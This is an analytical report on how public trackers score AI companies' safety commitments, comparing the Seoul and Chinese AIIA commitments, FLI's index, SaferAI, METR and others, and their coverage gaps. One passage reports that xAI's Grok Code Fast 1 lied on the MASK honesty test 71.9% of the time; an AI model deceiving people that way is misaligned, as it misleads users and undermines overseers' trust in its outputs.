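# What public trackers of AI company commitments miss

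## How the public trackers work

Since 2023, AI companies have made commitments, meaning public promises about their safety practices. They made some on their own and others by signing a joint text at a government's invitation. A tracker is a public resource that records or scores what companies promised and what they then did, and that its makers intend to update or reissue. Most trackers rely heavily on document-based monitoring, which means judging a company from published texts such as policies, web pages and the reports that accompany new models (often called model cards or system cards). A coverage gap is any company, text or practice that a tracker's method does not cover.

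To check whether companies have kept their promises, the makers of a tracker have to list the firms, collect the texts, turn each promise into a test, look for evidence, mark the result, and update it later. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, made such a promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and the published verdicts on the company differ widely. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, listed xAI among the signatories that had not fulfilled every part of the promise. That December *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the French nonprofit SaferAI, counted xAI among twelve companies that had published the safety framework they had promised, and scored xAI's framework at 16%. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave the company an F overall. These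 verdicts are compatible because the organisations asked different questions, and more than a year separates the earliest from the latest.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, on 21 May 2024. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves in an unofficial copy, contains one promise with a date attached: each signatory would publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's document on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Eight numbered paragraphs set out the rest. Signatories undertake to:

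- I. assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of the model, including before deployment;
- II. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and check whether a model has crossed them;
- III. explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds;
- IV. set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all;
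- V. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
- VI. adhere to paragraphs I to V, and assign people and resources to the task;
- VII. be publicly transparent about how they carry out the above;
- VIII. explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Anyone can check online whether a company published a framework by a given day. Much of the rest of the Seoul text is harder to hold a company to. "As appropriate" qualifies both the duty to assess risk before and during training and the use of outside evaluators. Paragraph IV applies only once a model reaches a threshold, and the company usually measures this itself. Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial matters out of proportion to the benefit to society, so a company can sometimes stay silent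 without breaking its commitment. The preamble also lets a company change its approach over time if it publicly explains the change and its reasons. Weakening a framework therefore does not automatically break the commitments, though doing so without explanation probably does.

Sixteen organisations originally signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The British government added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts four later signatories in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), for a total of twenty. Comparing the original names with METR's lists shows that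 the four are 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA.

The text sets the deadline as the summit in France, without giving a day. The Midas Project took it to be 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit began. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the same date.

### From a promise to a mark

xAI was one of the first sixteen signatories, so any tracker that starts from the Seoul list will include it. Other trackers choose firms by the strength of their models or by whether they have published a framework, and arrive at different lists.

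Even collecting the policies requires deciding what counts as one. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months late. The draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page of links to the documents, lists the draft under "published company policies" with the word "Draft" beside it. A reader who only counted the entries there would conclude that xAI had met the deadline, but might well conclude otherwise after opening the document.

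The next step is to write a test, which is where trackers have the most leeway. The simplest test is whether the company has published a safety framework. METR counted twelve signatories that had, as of December 2025. By Stelling and colleagues' count, six others (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had not. The remaining two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR set both apart from the other firms without a framework. The share of signatories that have published is 60% if neither counts and 70% if both do. In February 2025, the Midas Project applied a stricter test to the original sixteen signatories by checking whether each had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six passed.

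Vaguer promises need more interpretation. The best-documented example concerns the older voluntary commitments that sixteen AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as closely as possible to the original. One commitment included "empowering trust and safety teams". To earn the point, a company had to name such a team publicly, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. Even with yes-or-no questions and written criteria, they agreed on only 363 pairs (75.6%). The whole team then settled the other 117 by discussion.

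Trackers also differ in what evidence they count, and this choice can reverse a ranking. SaferAI used to rate companies on everything they had published. For the 2025 study, the researchers read only the frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, while a model card records what the company did once, and that counting everything would favor companies that publish a lot. On that basis, Meta (21%) ranks just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counted safety research and model cards, Google DeepMind had 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They mention this as a limitation of their method, since a company's score for what its framework contains does not fall when the company ignores the framework.

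Finally, a tracker's marks go out of date. xAI's August 2025 version changed the appropriate verdict from "no proper framework" to "late framework", which a verdict from February could not have reflected. Marks are delayed first by detection lag, the time between a change in a company's practice and the day outsiders could learn of it, and then by the time it takes to produce the tracker. Wang and colleagues stopped gathering evidence on 31 December 2024 and published in August 2025. SaferAI's December 2025 study used a version of Anthropic's framework that Anthropic replaced two months later.

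### Seven resources side by side

The Midas Project runs two trackers: the Seoul Tracker, which grades companies on a single promise, and Watchtower, which keeps a running record of policy changes and violations. METR's list links to the frameworks and compares their contents, but METR doesn't grade them and says that inclusion is not an endorsement. The White House study is a one-off, so it isn't strictly a tracker, but its scoring method is public down to the individual mark.

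| Resource | What it covers | Evidence | Output | Latest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Tracker (The Midas Project) | The Seoul promise, first 16 signatories | Published frameworks | Letter grades | Report of February 2025 |
| Watchtower (The Midas Project) | Policy changes and violations at major AI companies | Policies, model reports, replies from companies | Log of entries | Running; includes events of February 2026 |
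| AI Lab Watch | Safety practice at leading companies | Public documents and research | Percentage scores | 15 September 2025, according to Future of Life Institute |
| SaferAI ratings | Contents of safety frameworks (12 in the 2025 study) | The frameworks alone | Percentage scores on 65 criteria | July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute |
| FLI AI Safety Index | Nine companies, 37 indicators | Public documents, news, benchmarks, company survey | Letter grades | July 2026 |
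| METR's list of safety policies | Seoul signatories and published frameworks | The frameworks | Links and comparison, no marks | December 2025 |
| White House scoring (Wang and colleagues) | 16 signatories, 30 indicators | Companies' own documents | Percentage scores | August 2025, single edition |

Searches found nothing newer than July 2026 for any of the scored resources. In autumn 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still featured the Summer 2026 edition on its homepage, and the latest version of METR's comparison was still from December 2025.

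### Three ways of handling missing evidence

Trackers that judge companies use a violation log, a rubric score or an expert grade. The difference matters most when there is no public evidence of whether a company kept a commitment.

A violation log is a tracker that lists broken promises or changed policies as its makers find them. Watchtower is the main example. One of its xAI entries concerns the company's August 2025 framework, which ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Readers may side with either party, but they can check the rule, the score and the order of events.

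A log doesn't show why a company has no entry. The company may have kept its promises, nobody may have checked, or it may have published too little for anyone to find a violation. xAI could be caught breaking the MASK rule only because it had committed to a specific number and then released a result. Logs therefore tend to be longest for companies that make precise promises and report on them, which makes counting entries a poor way to compare companies. The cases Gallagher discusses come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which have published frameworks.

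A rubric score comes from a fixed list of indicators, each marked on the available evidence. Wang and colleagues gave 0 both when they found no relevant document and when the documents they found did not prove that the indicator was met. They acknowledge that a company may therefore do what it promised and still score 0 because it never published proof. Conversely, companies that make no audio or image models could earn full marks for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. An alternative would be a separate mark, "not observable", for promises that nobody can judge from the available evidence. If the evidence confirms 15 of a company's 30 indicators, contradicts 5 and leaves 10 open, a rubric that gives 0 for every blank yields 50%. If the ten open indicators are treated as unknown, the true figure could be anywhere between 50% and 83%. These are the score's bounds, the lowest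 and highest values it could take given what nobody observed.

SaferAI's zeros are different. Its scale runs from 0% for a criterion that the framework doesn't mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90, and firm language scores higher than "we may consider". The raters have the whole framework, so they can confirm that it doesn't mention an internal audit, for example. A zero is therefore sound evidence about the document, but much weaker evidence about the company. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practice and thin documentation can score below one with weak practice and good documentation. They respond that they chose criteria that companies ought to document publicly anyway. If a framework omits something, outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to, whatever it does internally. That seems right for judging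 frameworks, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what xAI actually did.

Some trackers use expert grades, and the FLI index is the largest of these. Each reviewer decides how to grade missing information. One may treat it as failure and another may give the company some benefit of the doubt, but readers normally see only the average.

### How FLI turns evidence into grades

FLI, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, has published four editions of its index since late 2024. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff kept 35 indicators from the previous round and added one on safety incidents and one on military use. The 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10).

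The staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public, including model cards, research papers, policies, press reports and results on outside safety benchmarks. To fill gaps, they e-mailed the nine companies a 35-question survey on 20 April, with questions on whistleblowing, external testing and the use of models inside the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier editions. The reviewers therefore had self-reported answers from five companies and only what outsiders could find on the other four. Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies claim.

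FLI put all of this into grading sheets, one set per domain, which arranged the evidence by company and indicator and included notes on the relevant law in China, the European Union and several American states. Seven outside experts received the sheets, and each gave every company a letter grade in the domains closest to their expertise. They graded against a description of absolute performance, not against the other companies. FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer could base a grade on one indicator and ignore another. Letters convert to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, and a plus or minus moves the value by 0.3). The domain score is the average of the reviewers' numbers, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential.

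The arrow marking OpenAI's decline on the scorecard may reflect a very small difference in scoring. The scorecard appears to round grades down, since it lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C and a C+ starts at 2.3. If four reviewers graded a given domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B- there instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by about 0.03 (0.7 ÷ 4 ÷ 6), and OpenAI would have kept its C+ from the previous edition.

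The overall grade is also a poor measure of whether a company has kept its Seoul commitments. Adherence to them is one of ten indicators under information sharing. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, it would make up a tenth of a sixth of the overall score, or less than 2%. The safety frameworks domain is more relevant because its four indicators, which FLI adopted from SaferAI, concern the contents of the document that signatories promised. xAI has a D in that domain, well above its overall F and better than the D- of Z.ai, another signatory, which has published no framework. Readers interested in the Seoul commitments will learn more from that domain's grade and the evidence in the grading sheets than from the overall grade.

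### Where the gaps enter

Five coverage gaps recur across these trackers, and each arises at a particular step in building them. The makers leave out some companies when they choose which ones to track. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, did not sign the commitments at Seoul and have published no framework, so a tracker built from the list of signatories or from the published frameworks omits both.

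Trackers miss documents in some languages because of how their makers collect texts. Wang and colleagues, for example, supplemented their manual search with an automated one that used an English query. This is reasonable for sixteen companies that mostly publish in English, but it would be a serious handicap in tracking Chinese companies. Collection also misses policies that a company never publishes.

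When tracker makers gather evidence, they can miss practices that companies don't disclose. For example, the Future of Life Institute says it does not assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. A tracker's tests and scoring rules then determine whether a missed practice appears as a zero, a lower grade or nothing at all. Updates can also stop while the old scores stay online, as happened at AI Lab Watch in September 2025.

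## Which companies get tracked

Trackers usually cover either the companies that signed a joint text or the developers of the strongest models. The first method leaves out companies that never signed, however strong their models are, and the second leaves out companies that made a promise but build weaker models. For example, only seven of the sixteen companies that originally signed the Seoul Commitments are among the nine in FLI's Summer 2026 index.

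### Choosing by signature

The Midas Project chose companies for its Seoul Tracker based on who had signed the commitments, and METR did the same for its list of twenty. Every company on such a list made the same promise, so a tracker can fairly apply the same test to all of them, and critics can't easily accuse its makers of singling out companies.

A tracker's makers still have to choose which text to start from. At a side event of the Seoul summit, 14 companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which The Korea Times (2024) describes as a promise to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone can benefit from AI. Eight of them also signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce and SK Telecom did not. A tracker of "what companies promised at Seoul" could therefore cover the 16 companies that signed the Commitments, the 14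 that announced the Pledge, or 22 if it included both texts.

Lists of signatories can also miss newer companies. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two American startups led by former OpenAI executives, did not exist when the summit took place, and neither was among the twenty signatories on METR's list in December 2025. Companies can join late, as four did, but nothing obliges them to. Because signing is voluntary, an average across signatories covers only companies that agreed to make commitments. Wang and colleagues found that signatories of the White House commitments scored 52% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83%. Companies that refused to sign might well do worse.

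SaferAI's 2025 study narrowed the list further by scoring only companies with a published framework. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted all its peers' best practices would score 54%, triple the current median of about 18%. That calculation omits eight of the twenty Seoul signatories. Giving all eight a zero would lower the median to the midpoint between the second- and third-lowest scores of the twelve published frameworks. Zeros would be harsh on IBM and Samsung, which published related documents, but leaving all eight out lets a company avoid a low score by publishing nothing.

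### Choosing by capability: FLI's rule in 2026

The Future of Life Institute focuses on companies that have released the most capable models available, or that did so in the past and still invest in new ones. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff consulted the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. They also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier systems, and required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

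DeepSeek did not have a model in the top ten when FLI made its selection. FLI kept the company for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research aimed at superintelligence. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the selection date, so the exception looks sensible in hindsight. But only a company already in the index could receive it. A newcomer just below the cutoff in April could have released an equally strong model in May and still been absent in July.

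A leaderboard is a convenient way to choose which companies to track, but it ranks models by users' votes. Those votes measure which answers people prefer, which is only loosely related to how much a model could help someone build a weapon. And a company that develops a powerful model without releasing it has no rank.

The requirement for one company per continent affects the findings too. Mistral, which had no grade in the previous edition, is the only European company in the index, and it came last with 0.33 out of a possible 4.3. FLI concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem because the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. That is true in a limited sense, but the index covers too few companies to compare regions. One of its five American companies failed (counting Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it), as did one of its three Chinese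 companies and its only European one. The index includes no companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates or Canada, which together have five Seoul signatories. FLI says it plans to add regions and companies.

FLI links to an archived copy of the April leaderboard, so readers can check the ranks. But they can't reconstruct the list of nine from it because FLI doesn't explain how it combined rank, investment and region. It mentions a top ten only when explaining the exception for DeepSeek. Readers can't tell whether Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is absent because of its rank, its investment or something else.

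### Which developers appear where

Four of the resources have lists of companies that a reader can check one by one. For 26 developers, including several that attract little attention, the overlap looks like this:

| Developers | Seoul Tracker (Feb 2025) | METR's list (Dec 2025) | SaferAI study (Dec 2025) | FLI index (July 2026) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
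| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Mistral, Z.ai | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Magic, NVIDIA | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| LG AI Research, Moonshot AI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | No | No | No | No | 0 |

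Four developers appear in only one resource and another four in none. Many other companies train language models and could be added to the last row, so the share of untracked developers depends on how many are listed. AI Lab Watch and Watchtower focus on leading companies, so including these two resources would probably add marks mostly to the upper rows.

A "yes" can also mean very little. For 01.AI and MiniMax, it means only that METR lists them among the signatories without a framework. The Seoul Tracker graded IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, but its report dates from February 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among the industry's largest companies, yet the resources that include them mainly cover the content of their frameworks, not what the companies do.

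### The share of companies with a published framework

METR's count of published frameworks has barely changed since the Paris summit. In the week of the summit, Zach Stein-Perlman, who built AI Lab Watch, estimated that half of the companies that had promised a framework had produced one. An early version of METR's list showed eleven companies with frameworks and NVIDIA still among those without one. METR (2025) counted twelve in the March edition of its comparison, and the December 2025 edition, still the latest, lists the same twelve. The Future of Life Institute has a later figure for the nine companies it tracks. In July 2026 it urged Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai to publish a framework, which leaves five companies that had one.

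| Companies counted | With a framework | Share | Share if IBM's and Samsung's documents count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 signatories (December 2025) | 10 | 63% | 75% |
| All 20 signatories (December 2025) | 12 | 60% | 70% |
| FLI's nine (July 2026) | 5 | 56% | 56% |

The shares in the third column are close together partly by chance. The same five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) have frameworks on every list, but the companies without frameworks differ. They include Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories, which few people would place at the frontier, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek on FLI's list, which never signed. The signatories' share depends more on whether IBM and Samsung count than on whether the list has sixteen signatories or twenty.

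The choice of denominator matters much more when counting what the frameworks contain. METR found that eight of the twelve set out conditions for halting the development of a model. That is 67% of the frameworks but 40% of the twenty signatories. Among the original sixteen signatories, the count is six (38%), and among FLI's nine companies it is four (44%). A journalist could cite the same page to claim that two-thirds of AI companies have said when they would stop development, or that most have not. Today's figures may be lower, because FLI reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

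### Companies that promise nothing

A company that makes no commitments can't break any, so it stays out of the violation logs no matter how unsafe it is. When a company's specific commitments lead to log entries, its lawyers have a reason to recommend making fewer or vaguer ones. A public list of broken promises may therefore discourage companies from making promises that outsiders can check.

The strength of this effect is hard to judge, since companies have other reasons to be vague, such as legal liability and competition. They were vague before anyone had graded them on the Seoul promise. In February 2025, Stein-Perlman described how a company could write a framework that changed nothing about its behavior. The company would set vague or extremely high danger thresholds, leave the testing unspecified, promise to make models safe without explaining how, and include no means of accountability.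 He thought the frameworks published for the Paris summit largely fit this description. Trackers may have made vagueness more attractive since then, but they can't have caused most of it.

Some evidence also suggests that companies don't simply withdraw when someone tracks them. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, points out in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that more than half the companies answered the latest survey, while early on they showed little or no interest. Tegmark has an obvious reason to say so, and xAI stopped answering that year. Answering a survey is also easier for a company than making a binding promise, so this is weak evidence about promises.

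The usual reply to this problem is that a tracker can also record refusals to commit. It could give each company a column and each safety practice a row, and mark each cell to show whether the company has made no promise, has made one, or demonstrably follows the practice. A company would then improve its record by promising something, and readers could see where it had promised nothing.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades every company on safety frameworks, whether or not the company promised one, and counts a refusal to answer its survey as an indicator. This removes the advantage of staying silent, but it also blurs the difference between a broken promise and no promise. Z.ai signed the Seoul Commitments and Alibaba Cloud didn't, but neither has a safety framework. Both got a D- for safety frameworks and a D for information sharing, where FLI counts adherence to the commitments.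 Mistral signed and DeepSeek didn't, and both got an F for safety frameworks and a D- for information sharing. These grades may suit readers who want to know which companies are safe, but readers who want to know which companies keep their promises need separate marks for "never promised" and "promised but not done".

Recording refusal has another weakness, because a tracker that gives credit for any promise will reward empty ones. The tracker's makers can fix this by wording the rows themselves, specifically enough that a vague statement doesn't qualify. METR's comparison is a useful model because it checks each framework for nine elements. Amazon, Naver and xAI, for example, say when they would halt the deployment of a model but not when they would halt its development, and Cohere says neither. METR compares only companies with a framework. If a tracker added the other signatories, and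 companies like DeepSeek that never signed, most of their cells would read "no promise found". Adding them would take some searching, but it would show readers that these companies have said less than Cohere, which a list of broken promises can't do.

### The case for leaving out smaller labs

Tracker makers have good reasons to leave small developers out. Detailed scoring takes a lot of work. FLI scores nine companies on 37 indicators, which makes 333 combinations to research, and covering all 26 developers in the table above would make 962. The expected benefit is also lower for small developers, because the Seoul promise concerns severe risks from frontier models and some signatories have little to report on that subject. METR notes that Cohere's framework concentrates on risks in particular domains, such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and less on catastrophic risks,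 so researchers would probably learn more from a week spent on OpenAI than from a week spent looking for Cohere's bioweapons thresholds.

This argument works best when a small company runs its models on its own servers. Few people use the model, and the company can monitor them, add safeguards later or switch the model off. The argument works badly for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. However small the developer, any number of people can use the model. The company can't recall it, and others can train its safeguards out. Pre-release testing is therefore the last point at which such a developer's safety promises can make much difference. Of the eight developers that appear in one resource or none, at least six have released open-weight models: 01.AI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, LG AI Research, MiniMax and Moonshot AI.

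Rank is also the wrong measure of risk for these models. Suppose an open-weight model is a year behind the frontier and ranks fifteenth. If the leading companies decided a year ago that models of that strength needed special safeguards, this one needs them now, and nobody can add them reliably once the weights are public. A rule that tracks only the top ten would keep missing such models, because the frontier has moved on by the time they reach that strength. A better rule would include any developer that has released a model above a fixed level of capability, such as the level at which a leading company's framework first called for extra protection. This rule would be harder to apply than a leaderboard cut-off, since someone would have to test the models, but it would follow the risk more closely.

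Mistral argues that FLI's approach penalises open models. The company told Axios that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine open models, which are a check on the power of a few companies. This is a fair objection to indicators that reward a developer for controlling how people use its model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Open-weight developers can make useful promises about what they will do before release. Stein-Perlman criticised Meta's 2025 framework overall but credited it for suggesting that Meta would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities.

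A tracker could cover each smaller developer with three or four yes-or-no questions and keep the full assessment of 37 indicators for developers above the capability threshold. For the 17 developers in the table that FLI leaves out, four questions would mean researching 68 answers, compared with 629 for the full assessment. Some of the questions could come from the Seoul text. In AGORA's copy, signatories also affirm that they will reward outsiders for finding vulnerabilities and will publicly report what their models can and can't do. Both are easy to look up for a company of any size.

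Another criterion could be whether the company has said what would make it adopt stricter measures. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models, so anyone tracking it would only need to watch for such a release. METR's *Published company policies* page links to an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers, which METR offers as an illustration, not a recommendation. Voluntary documents of this kind matter more for small labs because California's SB 53 requires only "large" frontier developers to publish a framework.

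### What a tracker should state about its list

A tracker should state the rule its makers used to choose companies and the date they applied it. If they used a ranking, they should archive it, as FLI did, and give the cut-off. They should explain each exception and name the companies they considered and rejected, with a reason for each, so that readers don't mistake a company's absence for a clean record. When a company drops off the list, its old marks should stay visible with the date of the last assessment. Any percentage should come with the number of companies behind it and an explanation of how the makers handled borderline cases.

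For the Seoul promise, a statement meeting this standard might read: "Of the 20 companies that had signed by December 2025, 12 had published a safety framework and six had not. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, which we do not count. This count excludes developers that did not sign, including Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. We found no published framework for most of them."

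## Chinese developers and documents not in English

Most large Chinese developers never signed the Seoul Commitments, but many of them signed a similar Chinese text seven months later, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), or AIIA Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under China's industry ministry, drafted the commitments and runs the alliance's secretariat. Seventeen companies signed at first. By January 2026, 22 had signed, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a Chinese-language report on AI safety governance.

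Seventeen of the 22 signatories, including Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent, appear in none of the four company lists compared in the previous section. The other five appear in at least one, but nobody scores them on the AIIA Commitments. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has indicators for the Seoul Commitments, the G7's reporting process and the EU's code of practice, but none for these. DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore count as non-signatories, although both signed the AIIA Commitments.

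### Who signed, and under what names

Three companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai), 01.AI and MiniMax, signed both texts. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) counted only Zhipu, because the other two joined the Seoul list later. It also reports that the Seoul organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, so the short list of Chinese names wasn't an oversight.

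Finding a company on the Chinese list can be harder than it sounds. Anyone who searches AGORA's English copy for "DeepSeek" will get no result, because the translator rendered the company's registered name literally, as "DeepQuest". Singer counts DeepSeek among the 17, and no other name on the list fits. Several other developers are just as easy to miss:

| Usual name | Name in the English copy | Chinese name to search for |
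|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research | 深度求索 |
| 01.AI | Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | 零一万物 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai Xiyu Technology | 稀宇科技 |
| Z.ai | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | 智谱 |
| ByteDance | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology (its cloud business) | 火山引擎 |

Five more companies had joined by July 2025: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. They make phones, network equipment and security software, and none is known mainly for large language models. Moonshot AI, which builds some of China's strongest models, is not among the 22 companies.

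### The six promises

Signatories of the AIIA Commitments promise to:

- I. appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set up specialist teams, define risk baselines, and take suitable precautions when they release open-source models;
- II. red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses) before each release or update;
- III. protect training data and users' data, for example against poisoning and leaks;
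- IV. monitor the hardware and software that their models run on, test them for vulnerabilities, and prepare for incidents;
- V. disclose their safety measures, and tell the public what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry;
- VI. research the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

Singer found strong similarities to the Seoul Commitments, including some identical wording, and thinks they directly inspired the Chinese text. Both sets of signatories promise red-teaming, organisational structures for safety, and openness about what their models can and can't do. The Chinese promises go further on data and infrastructure and specifically mention open-source releases.

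The differences matter more for a tracker. The Seoul signatories had to publish their risk thresholds, and their plans for models that reached them, by a fixed date. The AIIA signatories promised "realistic" risk baselines, with no deadline and no stated consequence for exceeding them. A company could keep all six AIIA promises and still have nothing that METR or SaferAI would count as a safety framework.

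Some of the six promises are still fairly easy to test. Promise V requires public information about each model, so a tracker's staff could check whether the model's documentation and service agreement cover its limitations and risks. They could partly check Promise I if a company named its head of AI safety. Promises III and IV mostly concern encryption, access controls and security tests inside the company, so a fair tracker would have to mark many of their indicators "not observable".

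The Chinese state is more closely involved in these promises than governments were in the Seoul ones. The industry ministry guides the alliance and houses CAICT, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations and self-discipline pledge, from 2019 and 2020, fed into binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So signatories may take the text more seriously than its vague wording suggests. But CAICT isn't an independent judge, since it wrote the promises, collects the companies' reports on them, and thanks Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and Tencent, all signatories, for help with its January 2026 report.

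### The July 2025 framework

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several other institutions released an expanded version in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a network of Chinese research institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. The *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), officially titled the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework in English, has seven promises.

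The first five commitments are unchanged, according to the *Special Edition* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows AI safety in China. The sixth now includes preventing the misuse of AI "in high-risk scenarios", but it no longer mentions agents or robots, and Concordia AI points out that nobody has defined the frontier risks it refers to. The seventh is about international cooperation. CAICT also announced that it would work with the signatories to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing.

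CnAISDA published the Chinese and English texts side by side, and they don't match exactly. In the Chinese version of promise V, companies undertake to *publicly* disclose (公开披露) what a model does, where it applies and what its limits are. The English version has only "Provide clear information", so someone scoring from it might give the point to a company that informs only its business customers. The English title added the word "security" in 2025, which could be mistaken for a wider scope. The Chinese titles of both years use the same word, 安全, which means both safety and security.

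### The dispute over DeepSeek

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, said that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments" and that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled the commitments they made there. A commenter called the article highly misleading. The commenter argued that the "second round" was only the alliance's plan for future work, which no company had signed yet, and that DeepSeek and other major companies had reported in July 2025 how they were carrying out the original promises. The commenter linked to a CAICT website as proof of those reports.

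A disclosure did take place. CAICT says that 18 companies disclosed 43 practices in July 2025, and it cites the same website, which Concordia AI described independently that month. CAICT had been collecting the practices since March. Concordia AI found the result "relatively generic", without much insight into individual companies. The record also seems thin. Eighteen companies with six promises each made 108 promises in total. If each practice came from one company and concerned one promise, the 43 practices would cover at most 40% of them.

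It is less clear whether DeepSeek took part, since neither CAICT's report nor Concordia AI's account names the 18 companies that reported. All 22 companies had signed by then, so four apparently reported nothing, and DeepSeek could be one of them. Elsewhere in its report, CAICT credits some signatories by name. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI security risks, iFlytek audited code and ran penetration tests on its training platform, and Tencent built a tool that scans AI infrastructure for vulnerabilities. These examples are self-reported, but a tracker could enter them as evidence for promises I and IV. The report gives no such example for DeepSeek and mentions it only as a model that other organisations run. The commenter's claim about DeepSeek is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and only the entries on the disclosure site could settle it.

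The "second round" is presumably the July 2025 framework. The commenter undersold this framework, which contains seven promises in the same form as the original six. The plan for disclosure and testing was in the accompanying announcement. The commenter has the better case on signatures. CAICT's announcement names the institutions that released the framework but no companies that signed it, and Concordia AI describes the five new names as joining the original 17, which include DeepSeek. Unless AI Frontiers had another list, readers can't infer anything about DeepSeek's intentions from its absence.

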